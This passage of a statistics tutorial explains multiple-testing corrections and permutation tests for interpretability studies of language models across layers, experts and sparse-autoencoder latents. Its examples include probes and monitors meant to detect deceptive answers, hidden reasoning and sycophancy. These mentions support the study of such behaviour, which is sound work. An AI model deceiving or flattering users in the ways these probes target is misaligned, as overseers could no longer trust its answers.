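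Few researchers would believe the uncorrected result for a salmon, but the same result from a living person would have looked plausible. In a longer article on the experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported that 67 of 260 fMRI papers from 2008 in the journal *NeuroImage* did not correct for multiple tests.

### From voxels to layers and experts

Suppose a researcher tests each of a model's 48 layers at the 5% level and the conditions do not differ. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

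$$1 - 0.95^{48} = 0.91 .$$

Testing every expert in a model with 48 layers and 128 experts per layer means running 6,144 tests. If no expert's activity truly differs between behaviours, a threshold of 0.05 will produce about 307 false positives on average, and a threshold of 0.001 will still produce about 6.

Layers are not independent, because each one adds to the hidden state it receives from the layer before. This lowers the 91% chance of at least one false positive, but it doesn't change the average number of false positives, which is $48 \times 0.05 = 2.4$. In the extreme case where all 48 layers hold the same information, either every test is a false positive, which happens 5% of the time, or none is. A run of ten significant layers may therefore be a single chance result, and is much weaker evidence than ten separate experiments.

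### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Three corrections are in common use. The second column of the table lists example p-values for eight layers in order of size, five of them below 0.05. The other columns give the limit that each correction sets at a 5% error rate.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
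| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.380 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

*Bonferroni* divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here eight, which gives a threshold of 0.00625. Only the first layer passes. This threshold keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive, at 5% or less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and eight probabilities of 0.00625 add up to 0.05. This is true whether or not the layers are independent.

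*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Here the first two layers pass. The family-wise error rate is still at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. Suppose that $m_0$ of the $m$ layers have no real difference. When the first of these passes, at most $m - m_0$ other layers have already passed, so the divisor is still at least $m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of these $m_0$ p-values to fall below $0.05/m_0$, and the probabilities again add up to at most 0.05.

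*Benjamini–Hochberg* sets a limit for each p-value by multiplying its rank, counted from the smallest, by 0.05 and dividing by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit and accepts that one and all smaller ones. The fourth-ranked layer passes because its p-value of 0.024 is below its limit of 0.025. The third therefore passes too, even though its p-value of 0.020 is above its own limit. Four layers pass in total.

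The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) points out that this rate equals the family-wise error rate if no real differences exist, because every discovery is then false. That is why neither kind of correction left any significant results in the salmon. If some differences are real, the false discovery rate is lower than the family-wise rate, so a test that controls it can use a less strict significance threshold.

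The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee does depend on how the tests are related. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, prove that it holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. Roughly, if a unit has no real effect, a high value of its statistic must not make high values of the others less likely. Neighbouring layers may well meet this condition. Experts in one layer may not, because a higher share of the tokens for one means a lower share for the rest. The theorem wouldn't cover them then, though the method might still work. A stricter version, valid under any dependence, also divides the limits by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For the eight layers this sum is 2.7, and only the first layer passes. For 6,144 experts it is 9.3.

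Every result that passes Bonferroni also passes Holm, and sometimes more do, so Bonferroni's main advantages are a p-value threshold that can be stated in advance and matching confidence intervals that are easy to construct. Holm suits a short list of tests where one false positive would change the conclusion, such as a claim that a particular layer detects deception. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through thousands of experts for candidates to examine with new data, where a few false leads do little harm. Its 5% limit on the expected share of false leads applies to the whole list, so a researcher who writes only about the listed experts in the middle layers can't assume that the limit holds for those.

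In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg for this kind of exploratory comparison. They had models list animals and tested, at every second layer, whether activations differed between moments when a model was about to stay in a category, such as sea animals, and moments when it was about to switch to another. Their conclusion is about the general pattern across layers, so an occasional false positive would not affect it. The choice of correction hardly matters here, because the p-values were below 0.0001 in all four models from layer 8 up.

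No correction can repair p-values that are wrong to begin with, such as those from shuffling single tokens instead of whole prompts.

### How many shuffles a correction needs

The smallest p-value that $B$ shuffles can produce is $1/(B+1)$, so a stricter limit requires more shuffles. With Bonferroni over 48 layers, $1/(B+1)$ must be at most $0.05/48$, which takes at least 959 shuffles. Over 6,144 experts, it takes at least 122,879. Holm requires just as many, because its first limit is the same. These minimums suffice only if no shuffled value reaches the real one.

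The researcher can use the same shuffles for every expert. But the study may have too few prompts. With two groups of ten, as in the Mixtral study, the smallest possible p-value for the size of a gap is 2/184,756, or 0.0000108. Bonferroni's limit for 6,144 experts is 0.0000081, so no expert could pass, however large the gap between its two groups.

Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer shuffles if many experts differ. If 100 of the 6,144 experts exceed all their shuffled values, 1,228 shuffles are enough for all 100 to pass. About 5 experts would exceed all 1,228 values by chance, which fits an error rate of 5% among the 100 that pass. Comparing every expert with the largest value in each shuffle also reduces the number of shuffles needed, as explained in the next case.

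### Untrained networks

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on the inner workings of AI models has a dead-salmon problem, because its methods find plausible explanations even in networks that have learned nothing. They gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT, an early language model, that had random weights. At each layer, they correlated the main directions of variation in the activations with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

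These two results have different causes. Méloux and colleagues expect the correlations to disappear after correction for multiple tests, as the salmon's active voxels did. The probe's success may have a systematic cause. A network with random weights scrambles the same word in much the same way each time, so reviews with different words produce different activations. A probe can learn to associate the activations produced by "terrible" with negative reviews, where the word tends to occur.

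They cite similar findings for other methods. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can look sensible even after its weights are randomised. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders find seemingly interpretable latents in transformers with random weights.

Their remedy is a test that replaces shuffled labels with random networks. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained model and to $B$ copies with random weights, then computes the p-value with the usual formula, counting the copies that score at least as high as the trained model. Méloux and colleagues tried this on three tasks with 100 random networks each:

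- *Sentiment.* Probes on every layer of the trained BERT were far better than guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks.
- *Parts of speech.* Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- *Geography.* They predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and measured the share of variance explained. In this task they randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45%. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

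Shuffling the labels tests whether activations are related to the labels at all. They are related in the random BERT, so a label shuffle with enough reviews would correctly give a significant result. Comparing against random networks tests whether training made the relationship stronger. The frozen router in the bilingual model served the same purpose.

The same baseline could help in studies of deception. A random network would have different activations for a prompt that calls it honest and one that calls it dishonest, because the words differ. A probe's score on random networks would show how much of the separation the wording alone can produce. But a random network can't lie, so the researcher would have to feed it text that the trained model wrote.

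Méloux and colleagues themselves call this baseline a low bar. Training changes almost everything about a network, so a trained model can outperform random ones for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested. For example, if harmful prompts are mostly about chemistry and benign ones about cooking, a trained model will probably represent the topics more clearly than a random network does, and a probe that detects only topic will pass the test.

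The null hypothesis also treats the trained network as one more random draw, which researchers know is false before they run the test. The size of the improvement over random networks is therefore more informative than the p-value. That size depends on what the researchers randomise. If they keep the trained embeddings, as in the geography task, the improvement measures only the contribution of the later layers.

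For some purposes, the comparison with a random network is irrelevant. A monitor that catches deceptive answers is useful even if a random network would carry the same information. Failing the test also doesn't show that the information is missing. Méloux and colleagues stress that the BERT layers that failed the parts-of-speech test still contain that information, much of which comes straight from the embeddings.

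This baseline takes more computation when many layers are tested. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, but a Bonferroni correction across BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of 0.0042, which would take 239 networks. A 48-layer model would need 959, and each network has to process every text.

Méloux and colleagues also want researchers to report uncertainty and to check whether the evidence supports only one explanation. In their example, two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. An explanation based only on A predicts the output perfectly, and so does one based only on B. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by collecting more data of the same kind, but they can by switching on one component at a time, because either one alone turns on the output.

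### Which experts matter?

An expert that a model uses more often under one condition may not matter to the behaviour. Engineers often shrink mixture-of-experts models on a related assumption, removing the experts that seem least important according to statistics about their use and output. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) tested this assumption for four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, the expert's average weight when selected, the average size of its output and how much its output varies.

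They tested four measures at five layers in each of three models (OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite), which makes 60 combinations of measure and layer. For each combination, at each of 200 token positions, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the measure and recorded how much worse the model predicted the next token. They then did the same for the lowest-ranked active expert. If the measure works, removing the highest-ranked expert should do more harm.

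They report the effect as Cohen's $d$, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. A result had to pass a t-test of the average difference at the Bonferroni limit for the 20 tests in each model, $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. It also had to agree with the Wilcoxon test, which uses ranks and is less sensitive to a few extreme values. None of the 60 combinations met both conditions.

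To check that the method could detect an effect at all, they ran a control using the weight the router assigns each expert for the token in question, a measure that should work better. In OLMoE, only the last of the five layers tested passed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 ($d = 0.231$, $p = 0.0013$). No layer passed in the other two models.

Engmann and colleagues base their conclusion on the contrast between this effect and the 60 others, but one of the 60 is almost identical to it:

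| | $d$ | 95% interval | t-test | Wilcoxon | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output variation, Qwen, last layer | 0.222 | 0.08 to 0.36 | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.0025 |
| Router weight for the token, OLMoE, last layer | 0.231 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 0.0013 | 0.019 | 0.01 |

The Qwen and OLMoE results each pass their significance threshold on the t-test but miss it on the Wilcoxon test. Engmann and colleagues dismiss the Qwen result as noise because of this disagreement, but accept the OLMoE result on its t-test alone. Applying the same rule to both would mean accepting both or neither.

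Disagreement between the two tests isn't a reliable sign of noise. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE's last layer, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) rose by 0.431 nats on average. But the median rise was below 0.02 nats, and the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats at the worst 5% of positions. If single experts also matter at only a few positions, the average can shift while the typical position hardly changes.

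The 60 results also contain a weak pattern that separate tests can't detect. For the size of an expert's output, 14 of the 15 effects are positive, with an average of 0.065. If the 15 results were independent, at least 14 would share a sign by chance about once in a thousand times, or once in 250 after correcting for the choice of four measures. They may not be independent, and a pattern noticed after the fact deserves some suspicion. But with 200 positions and a limit of 0.0025, a true effect of 0.1 would pass the t-test only about 5% of the time. The control shows only that the method can find an effect as large as about 0.23.

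The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that none of the four measures predicts an expert's importance well. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an effect of 0.065 would mean that removing the expert with the larger output does more harm than removing the other at about 53% of positions. That is too close to 50% to identify which expert matters for a given token. So a difference in routing between honest and deceptive answers doesn't show that the experts involved affect the answer. Researchers have to remove or alter the experts to find out.

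### Which tests belong together?

A correction depends on the number of tests in the family, so researchers have to decide which tests to include. One workable rule is to include every test that could have supported the same claim by itself. If researchers would have reported a "deception layer" wherever they found one, the family includes the tests on all the layers, even those they tested but did not report. Engmann and colleagues corrected each model separately, which allows up to a 5% chance of a false positive in each model, or 14% across three independent models. Their conclusion covers all three models, so the family should contain all 60 tests, with a limit of 0.0008. The Qwen result would then fail on the t-test too.

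A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction, because extra tests only make it harder to support. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, adding tests can help a weak result. In the list of eight layers, the p-value of 0.045 did not pass. Adding 24 tests of obvious differences, all with tiny p-values, would raise its limit to 0.0453 and make it significant.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) test whether a model reasons internally when nobody asks it to write out its steps, and explain how they grouped their tests. Their score is positive if the model's behaviour under a neutral prompt is closer to its behaviour when told to reason step by step than to its behaviour when told to answer directly. They computed it for two versions of Qwen3-4B, on two software set-ups and four sets of 50 questions. Two sets, school mathematics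 and yes–no questions, require several steps of reasoning. The other two, single-step arithmetic and simple facts, are controls on which the score should be near zero.

Singh and colleagues treated these 16 tests as one family because they carry the paper's main claims. They put 24 checks that recompute the score without one of its components into a second family. Those checks examine whether results already tested are robust, so including them in the first family would make its significance threshold needlessly strict. Seven of the 16 main results had p-values below 0.05, and six remained significant after Holm's correction. All four results for school mathematics passed the correction easily.

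The result that lost significance after correction was a control, single-step arithmetic in one version of the model. Its score was 0.578, and its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461. The researchers hope for a non-significant result on a control, so correction makes it easier to get the answer they want. A more cautious report would give uncorrected p-values for controls and mention that eight tests have about a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

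Singh and colleagues rightly point out that a non-significant result does not show that the score is zero. The p-value of 0.046 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 1.15 for this control. The upper end isn't far below 1.41, the same model's score on school mathematics. All eight control scores are positive, with an average of 0.28, which leaves open the possibility that the score is slightly too high everywhere. The eight scores are not independent evidence, though, because both software set-ups use the same models and questions.

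Showing that two conditions are practically the same requires an equivalence test. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, for example scores between −0.3 and 0.3, and claims equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that range. With 50 questions, the interval for this control extends about 0.47 in each direction, so even an observed score of zero would not establish equivalence. If the true score were zero, the test would need nearly 400 questions for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

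## Similarity between vision and language models: picking the best layer

Researchers who measure something at every layer often report only the largest value. By chance alone, the largest of many values is higher than the value at a layer chosen in advance. This problem affects a well-known claim from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one is trained only on images and another only on text. As evidence, they showed that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that part of this trend arises because more capable models also tend to be wider and have more layers.

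### How to compare images with captions

Huh and colleagues ran a vision model on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model on their captions. The two models' vectors have different coordinates and often different lengths, so researchers can't compare them by subtracting one from the other. They instead compare which items have similar vectors within each model. For example, if a photo of a church and a photo of a cathedral have similar vectors in the vision model, they check whether the two captions also have similar vectors in the language model.

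Centered kernel alignment (CKA) makes this comparison over all pairs of items, so it is a global measure. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' vectors, with one row per item and the average row subtracted. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 if the dot products between items match up to a constant factor.

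Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure. For each item, it finds the $k$ nearest items (usually 10) in each model and takes the share that appear in both lists. The score is the average share over all items, and the distances to the neighbours don't affect it.

With either measure, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score.

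### Wider models look more similar by chance

Suppose the two models are unrelated and their coordinates are independent with variance 1. Each entry of $X^\top Y/(n-1)$ is the sample covariance between a coordinate of one model and a coordinate of the other. It averages zero, but its square averages $1/(n-1)$. With widths $d_x$ and $d_y$ there are $d_x d_y$ entries, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left\|\tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

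According to Gröger and colleagues, CKA still has a chance level of order $d/n$ after dividing by its denominator. For two models of width $d$ compared on $n$ items, with normally distributed coordinates, the chance level is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, this is 0.43 for a width of 768 and 0.80 for a width of 4,096.

Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, so their chance level is lower. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the captions:

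$$\frac{\sqrt{r_x r_y}}{n-1}.$$

Here $r$ is a layer's effective dimension, which is the square of the summed variances along the layer's main directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. It equals 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions. Effective dimensions of 50 and 100 give a chance level of 0.07.

The inflation persists when the models are similar. In the example with a width of 4,096, a true CKA of 0.25 would be estimated at about 0.85, compared with 0.80 for unrelated models.

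Neighbour overlap has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. This is derived in the same way as the chance overlap between two tokens' experts, and it does not depend on the model's width.

### Deeper models offer more layers to choose from

Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $M = L_A L_B$ pairs of layers. Suppose every pair has the same chance average $\mu$, and high values are no more likely than a normal-type bound with scale $\sigma$ allows. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest score then satisfies

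$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}] \le \mu + 3\sigma\sqrt{\ln M},$$

whether or not the layers are independent. For independent normal scores, the maximum averages 2.6 standard deviations above $\mu$ for two 12-layer models (144 pairs) and 3.6 for models with 80 and 40 layers (3,200 pairs).

How much this matters depends on $\sigma$. Shi and colleagues show that debiased CKA has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ under shuffling, which is 0.0014 for 1,024 items. If the scores are roughly normal, choosing the best of 3,200 pairs raises the score by only about 0.005. For ordinary CKA, unequal chance levels are a bigger problem, because layers with a high effective dimension score higher by chance and so are more likely to be picked.

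In small samples, chance alone can make the best layer look impressive. Suppose a researcher tests a probe at each of 32 layers on the same 40 items, half honest and half deceptive, and none of the layers contains any signal. If the layers are independent, the number of correct answers at each follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. The highest score across the 32 layers will average 26.5 correct answers, an accuracy of 66%. At a single layer chosen in advance, 26 or more correct answers would have a p-value of 0.04, but at least one of the 32 layers will reach 26 about 73% of the time. To keep the false-positive rate below 5%, the researcher should require at least 30 correct answers at the best layer, or 75%.

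A larger test set reduces the problem. Heidari and colleagues reported the best layer's AUROC for detecting evaluation prompts, using 100 prompts of each kind. Even with 80 independent layers and no signal, the best AUROC would average only about 0.60, so picking the best layer can't explain their scores above 0.7.

### Calibrating the maximum

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by shuffling which caption goes with which image:

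1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Put the captions in random order, using the same order for every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute every pair of layers and keep the maximum again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 500 times.
5. Pool $T$ with the shuffled maxima and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 5% of them exceed.
6. Report the score $\max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$, along with the usual permutation p-value.

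Dividing by $1-\tau$ keeps a perfect score at 1 and can also recover the true similarity. In the example with a width of 4,096, one pair of layers had a measured CKA of 0.85 and a chance level of 0.80, so its calibrated score is $0.05/0.20 = 0.25$, which equals the true similarity.

Correcting each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough. In simulations with unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found that scores computed this way still rose with the number of layers, while scores from the full procedure did not.

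They then repeated the original comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (match after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
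| Neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the apparent global convergence largely disappears, but convergence in local neighbourhoods remains. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

All 204 pairs remained significantly similar on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest that 500 shuffles allow. So vision and language models share some global structure, but the evidence that they share more of it as they improve weakened.

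The remaining correlation of 0.45 would be highly significant for 204 independent observations, but capability takes only 12 values here, one per language model. With 12 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.14, so we can't tell from these data whether the global trend is real.

The result for unbiased CKA is puzzling because calibration should hardly change it. Its average under shuffling is zero at any width, and its shuffled values vary very little at a single pair of layers. A few captions with extreme vectors could occasionally produce very high shuffled values and raise the threshold, but the reported correlations don't show whether this happened.

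### Did the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that it may have. The observed maximum and the threshold can come from different layers, because the threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest chance level. Suppose a small language model has a CKA of 0.30 with a vision model at its best layer, where the chance level is 0.05, and no other layer has a chance level above 0.10. A larger model scores 0.35 at the same layer, again with a chance level of 0.05, but also has a layer with a chance level of 0.25. If the thresholds equal the highest chance levels, the calibrated scores are

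$$\frac{0.30 - 0.10}{0.90} = 0.22 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.35 - 0.25}{0.75} = 0.13 .$$

The large model now looks less similar than the small one, although it is more similar at the layer that produced the maximum. Calibrating that layer alone would give 0.26 for the small model and 0.32 for the large one.

In the first LLaMA family of language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibrating the maximum changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. This reversal means that the calibrated maximum is a poor measure of how much similarity there is. It doesn't invalidate the permutation p-values, because the real maximum and the shuffled ones come from the same procedure.

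Other replies question what the surviving neighbour overlap means. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with more images to choose neighbours from. An image and its caption shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images, but only 0.8% among 15 million. The smaller overlap is still thousands of times the chance level, so a significance test would easily detect it despite its small size. The overlap stayed stable when they increased the number of neighbours along with the number of images. They conclude that the models agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. Among 1,024 varied images, for example, a car's ten nearest neighbours may just be the other vehicles.

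In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure. They linked the items in each model by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item, and counted the links that both trees contain. After the same calibration, this overlap also rose with capability. When they required the lengths of the shared links to agree as well, the trend flattened, and the same happened with neighbour overlap. They conclude that models converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on the distances.

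The overlap between trees is weaker evidence of shared global structure than it seems. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links the trees share. The tree overlap therefore mostly repeats the neighbour overlap for $k = 1$.

Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend with capability levels off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) report that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative enough. But they find that vision and language models remain much less similar to each other than two models of the same kind are.

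### Searching all layers for a difference between two conditions

A study of honest and deceptive prompts can use the same idea, with one change. Standardizing each layer by its own shuffled values before taking the maximum avoids the problem that Shi and colleagues identified:

1. Compute the chosen statistic at every layer with the real labels, for example the JSD between the pooled routing of the two conditions.
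2. Shuffle the labels of whole prompts once, and recompute the statistic at every layer under that shuffle. If the prompts are paired, swap labels only within pairs.
3. Repeat step 2 about 1,000 times. The result is a table with one row per labelling, including the real one, and one column per layer.
4. In each column, subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation.
5. In each row, keep the largest standardized value.
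6. For each layer, count the shuffles whose maximum is at least as large as that layer's real standardized value. Add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. This is the layer's adjusted p-value.

Any step that uses the labels, such as training a probe, belongs inside the loop. The adjusted p-values already account for the search, so comparing each one with 0.05 controls the family-wise error rate without a further Bonferroni correction.

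Suppose the procedure gives these values for three layers:

| Layer | Real JSD | Shuffled average | Shuffled standard deviation | Standardized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.092 | 0.064 | 0.008 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.006 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.210 | 0.190 | 0.020 | 1.0 |

If the layers are independent and the shuffled values roughly normal, about 5% of the shuffled maxima will exceed 2.1, so layers 5 and 20 pass. Layer 30 has the largest raw JSD, but it is only one standard deviation above its chance level. Without standardization, layer 30 would produce nearly all the shuffled maxima, and the threshold would be about 0.22, far above the values for layers 5 and 20. Chance levels can easily differ this much between layers, as they did in Mixtral.

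Gröger and colleagues found that standardized values can mislead as a measure of similarity when the shuffled values are skewed. The test above stays valid, but a layer whose shuffled values have a long upper tail will supply too many of the maxima, making similarity in the other layers harder to detect. Replacing each value with its rank within its column avoids this, though it takes more shuffles to tell the highest ranks apart.

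### Why one shuffle must cover every layer

Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. If a shuffle puts most of the long prompts in one group, the difference will rise at every layer that responds to length. Applying the same shuffle to every layer preserves this correlation, so the shuffled maxima reflect the effective number of separate chances to find a large difference.

With 48 independent layers and normal statistics, the 5% threshold is 3.07 standard deviations. If all 48 layers were identical, it would be 1.64, the same as for a single test. The threshold for real models falls in between, and the procedure gives the right value without estimating the correlations between layers. Bonferroni would require about 3.08 however correlated the layers were. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the correlations and give a threshold of about 3.07 even for identical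 layers.

The number of shuffles doesn't have to grow with the number of tests, because every layer is compared with the same list of maxima. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is 1/1,001, whether there are 48 layers or 6,144 experts. A Bonferroni correction for 6,144 experts requires at least 122,879 shuffles for an adjusted p-value to reach 0.05. The remaining reason to use more shuffles is precision, since the standard error of a p-value near 0.05 is 0.015 with 200 shuffles and 0.007 with 1,000.

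Using the maximum also helps when there are too few prompts for any expert to pass a Bonferroni correction. An expert can still pass the maximum-based test if its standardized gap exceeds nearly all the shuffled maxima.

Researchers who use code from Gröger and colleagues to compare conditions need to change it to shuffle the condition labels. The original code shuffles the pairing between images and captions, to test whether two models' representations are related. Suppose someone asks a model the same 200 questions under an honest and a deceptive system prompt, then shuffles which honest answer is paired with which deceptive one. The p-value will almost certainly be tiny because activations for the same question resemble each other under both prompts, so it would not be evidence about deception.

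### What to divide by

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, applied a maximum to the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They asked Qwen3-1.7B introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and practical ones, such as how to make tomato soup. They then looked for latents that were more active in introspective answers containing words about the mind or philosophy than in practical answers. (The "steering" in the title refers to later experiments in which they added the latents' directions to the hidden state.)

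The largest difference in average activation among about 32,000 latents was 31.55. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time. These maxima averaged 1.43, 95% of them fell between 0.60 and 3.34, and none reached 31.55.

They used raw differences because the standardized maximum was larger under random labels than under the real ones. This can happen because they standardized across latents, dividing each difference by the standard deviation of all the latents' differences under the same labelling. If the real labels make many latents differ, that standard deviation grows and the standardized maximum shrinks. For example, a largest difference of 30 under the real labels with a standard deviation of 1 gives 30, while a largest difference of 1.4 under random labels with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives about 47.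 Standardizing each latent's difference by its own standard deviation across label shuffles avoids this, because a real effect in other latents doesn't change the divisor.

Raw differences keep the test valid but make it less sensitive to latents with low activations. The most variable latents set the threshold at about 3, so a latent that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in every introspective answer could never reach it.

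The shuffle should also have moved all answers to a prompt together, because they are likely to activate similar latents. The model answered each of 40 prompts 100 times. In the extreme case where all 100 answers to a prompt activate a latent equally, chance differences would be about ten times as large, and the shuffled maxima would average about 14, with some as high as 33. Real answers to a prompt vary, so the difference of 31.55 would probably remain significant, but by a much smaller margin than in the published comparison.

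### Shuffling within layers

Researchers sometimes ask whether particular units matter beyond the layer they belong to. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked whether the same attention heads are involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief and when it judges a false statement. For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between true and false versions of the prompts, then counted the heads near the top of both lists. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the lists shared 13 of their top 15, while two random sets of 15 would share about one.

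But important heads may cluster in certain layers. If the top 15 heads for both tasks came from the same four layers of 8 heads each, random choices within those layers would share $15^2/32 \approx 7$ heads. Pandey therefore shuffled the heads only within each layer, which keeps the number of important heads per layer fixed for both tasks. In the eight models tested this way, none of the 10,000 shuffles matched the observed overlap, so clustering by layer can't explain it.

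This shuffle can't replace the shuffle of prompt labels. It holds the number of important heads in each layer constant, so it can't detect when a whole layer differs between conditions. It also keeps the prompts fixed, so it doesn't show whether new prompts would produce the same ranking.

### Avoiding the search

A researcher who fixes the layer in advance, for example because an earlier study found the effect there, needs no correction. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.5 standard deviations at a single layer chosen in advance, but 3.9 if the search covers 48 independent layers. Since the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, searching requires about two and a half times as many prompts. The increase is smaller if the layers are correlated. However, a researcher who fixes the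 layer may miss a difference that occurs in another one.

Another option is to choose the layer on one set of prompts and test it on another. The score on the second set has no selection bias, so unlike an adjusted p-value, it gives a fair estimate of how well the probe works. However, splitting the data in half makes the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. The true difference then has to be about 3.5 of the original standard deviations for the test to detect it reliably, even if the first half always identifies the right layer. The two halves are also independent only if related prompts, such as those from one template, stay in the same half.

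All of these tests may miss a weak difference that extends over many layers. Maris and Oostenveld (2007), in *Nonparametric statistical testing of EEG- and MEG-data*, developed a method for such patterns in recordings of brain activity, where an effect usually lasts for many consecutive time points. To apply it to layers, the researcher takes the standardized values from the table of shuffles and marks every layer whose value exceeds a modest threshold, such as 2. The researcher then groups adjacent marked layers into clusters and adds up the values in each cluster. The test compares the largest sum under the real labels with the largest sum in each shuffle.

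Ten adjacent layers with a value of 2.2 would each fall below the threshold of 3.07, but their sum of 22 might be larger than almost any sum in the shuffles. This depends on how strongly the layers are correlated, because correlated layers also produce long clusters by chance. The method needs units with a natural order, so it works for layers but not for the experts within a layer.

A significant cluster shows that the conditions differ somewhere, but not at which layers, because the p-value is for the sum over the whole cluster. If the true difference covers layers 15 to 20 and layers 12 to 14 exceed the threshold by chance, the cluster will run from 12 to 20. A higher threshold might shorten it or split it in two. A researcher therefore can't use the edge of a cluster to claim that a model starts to represent deception at layer 12. That claim needs a test of the individual layers, such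 as the adjusted p-values from the maximum. Even then, a significant result at layer 12 and a non-significant one at layer 11 don't show that the two layers differ.
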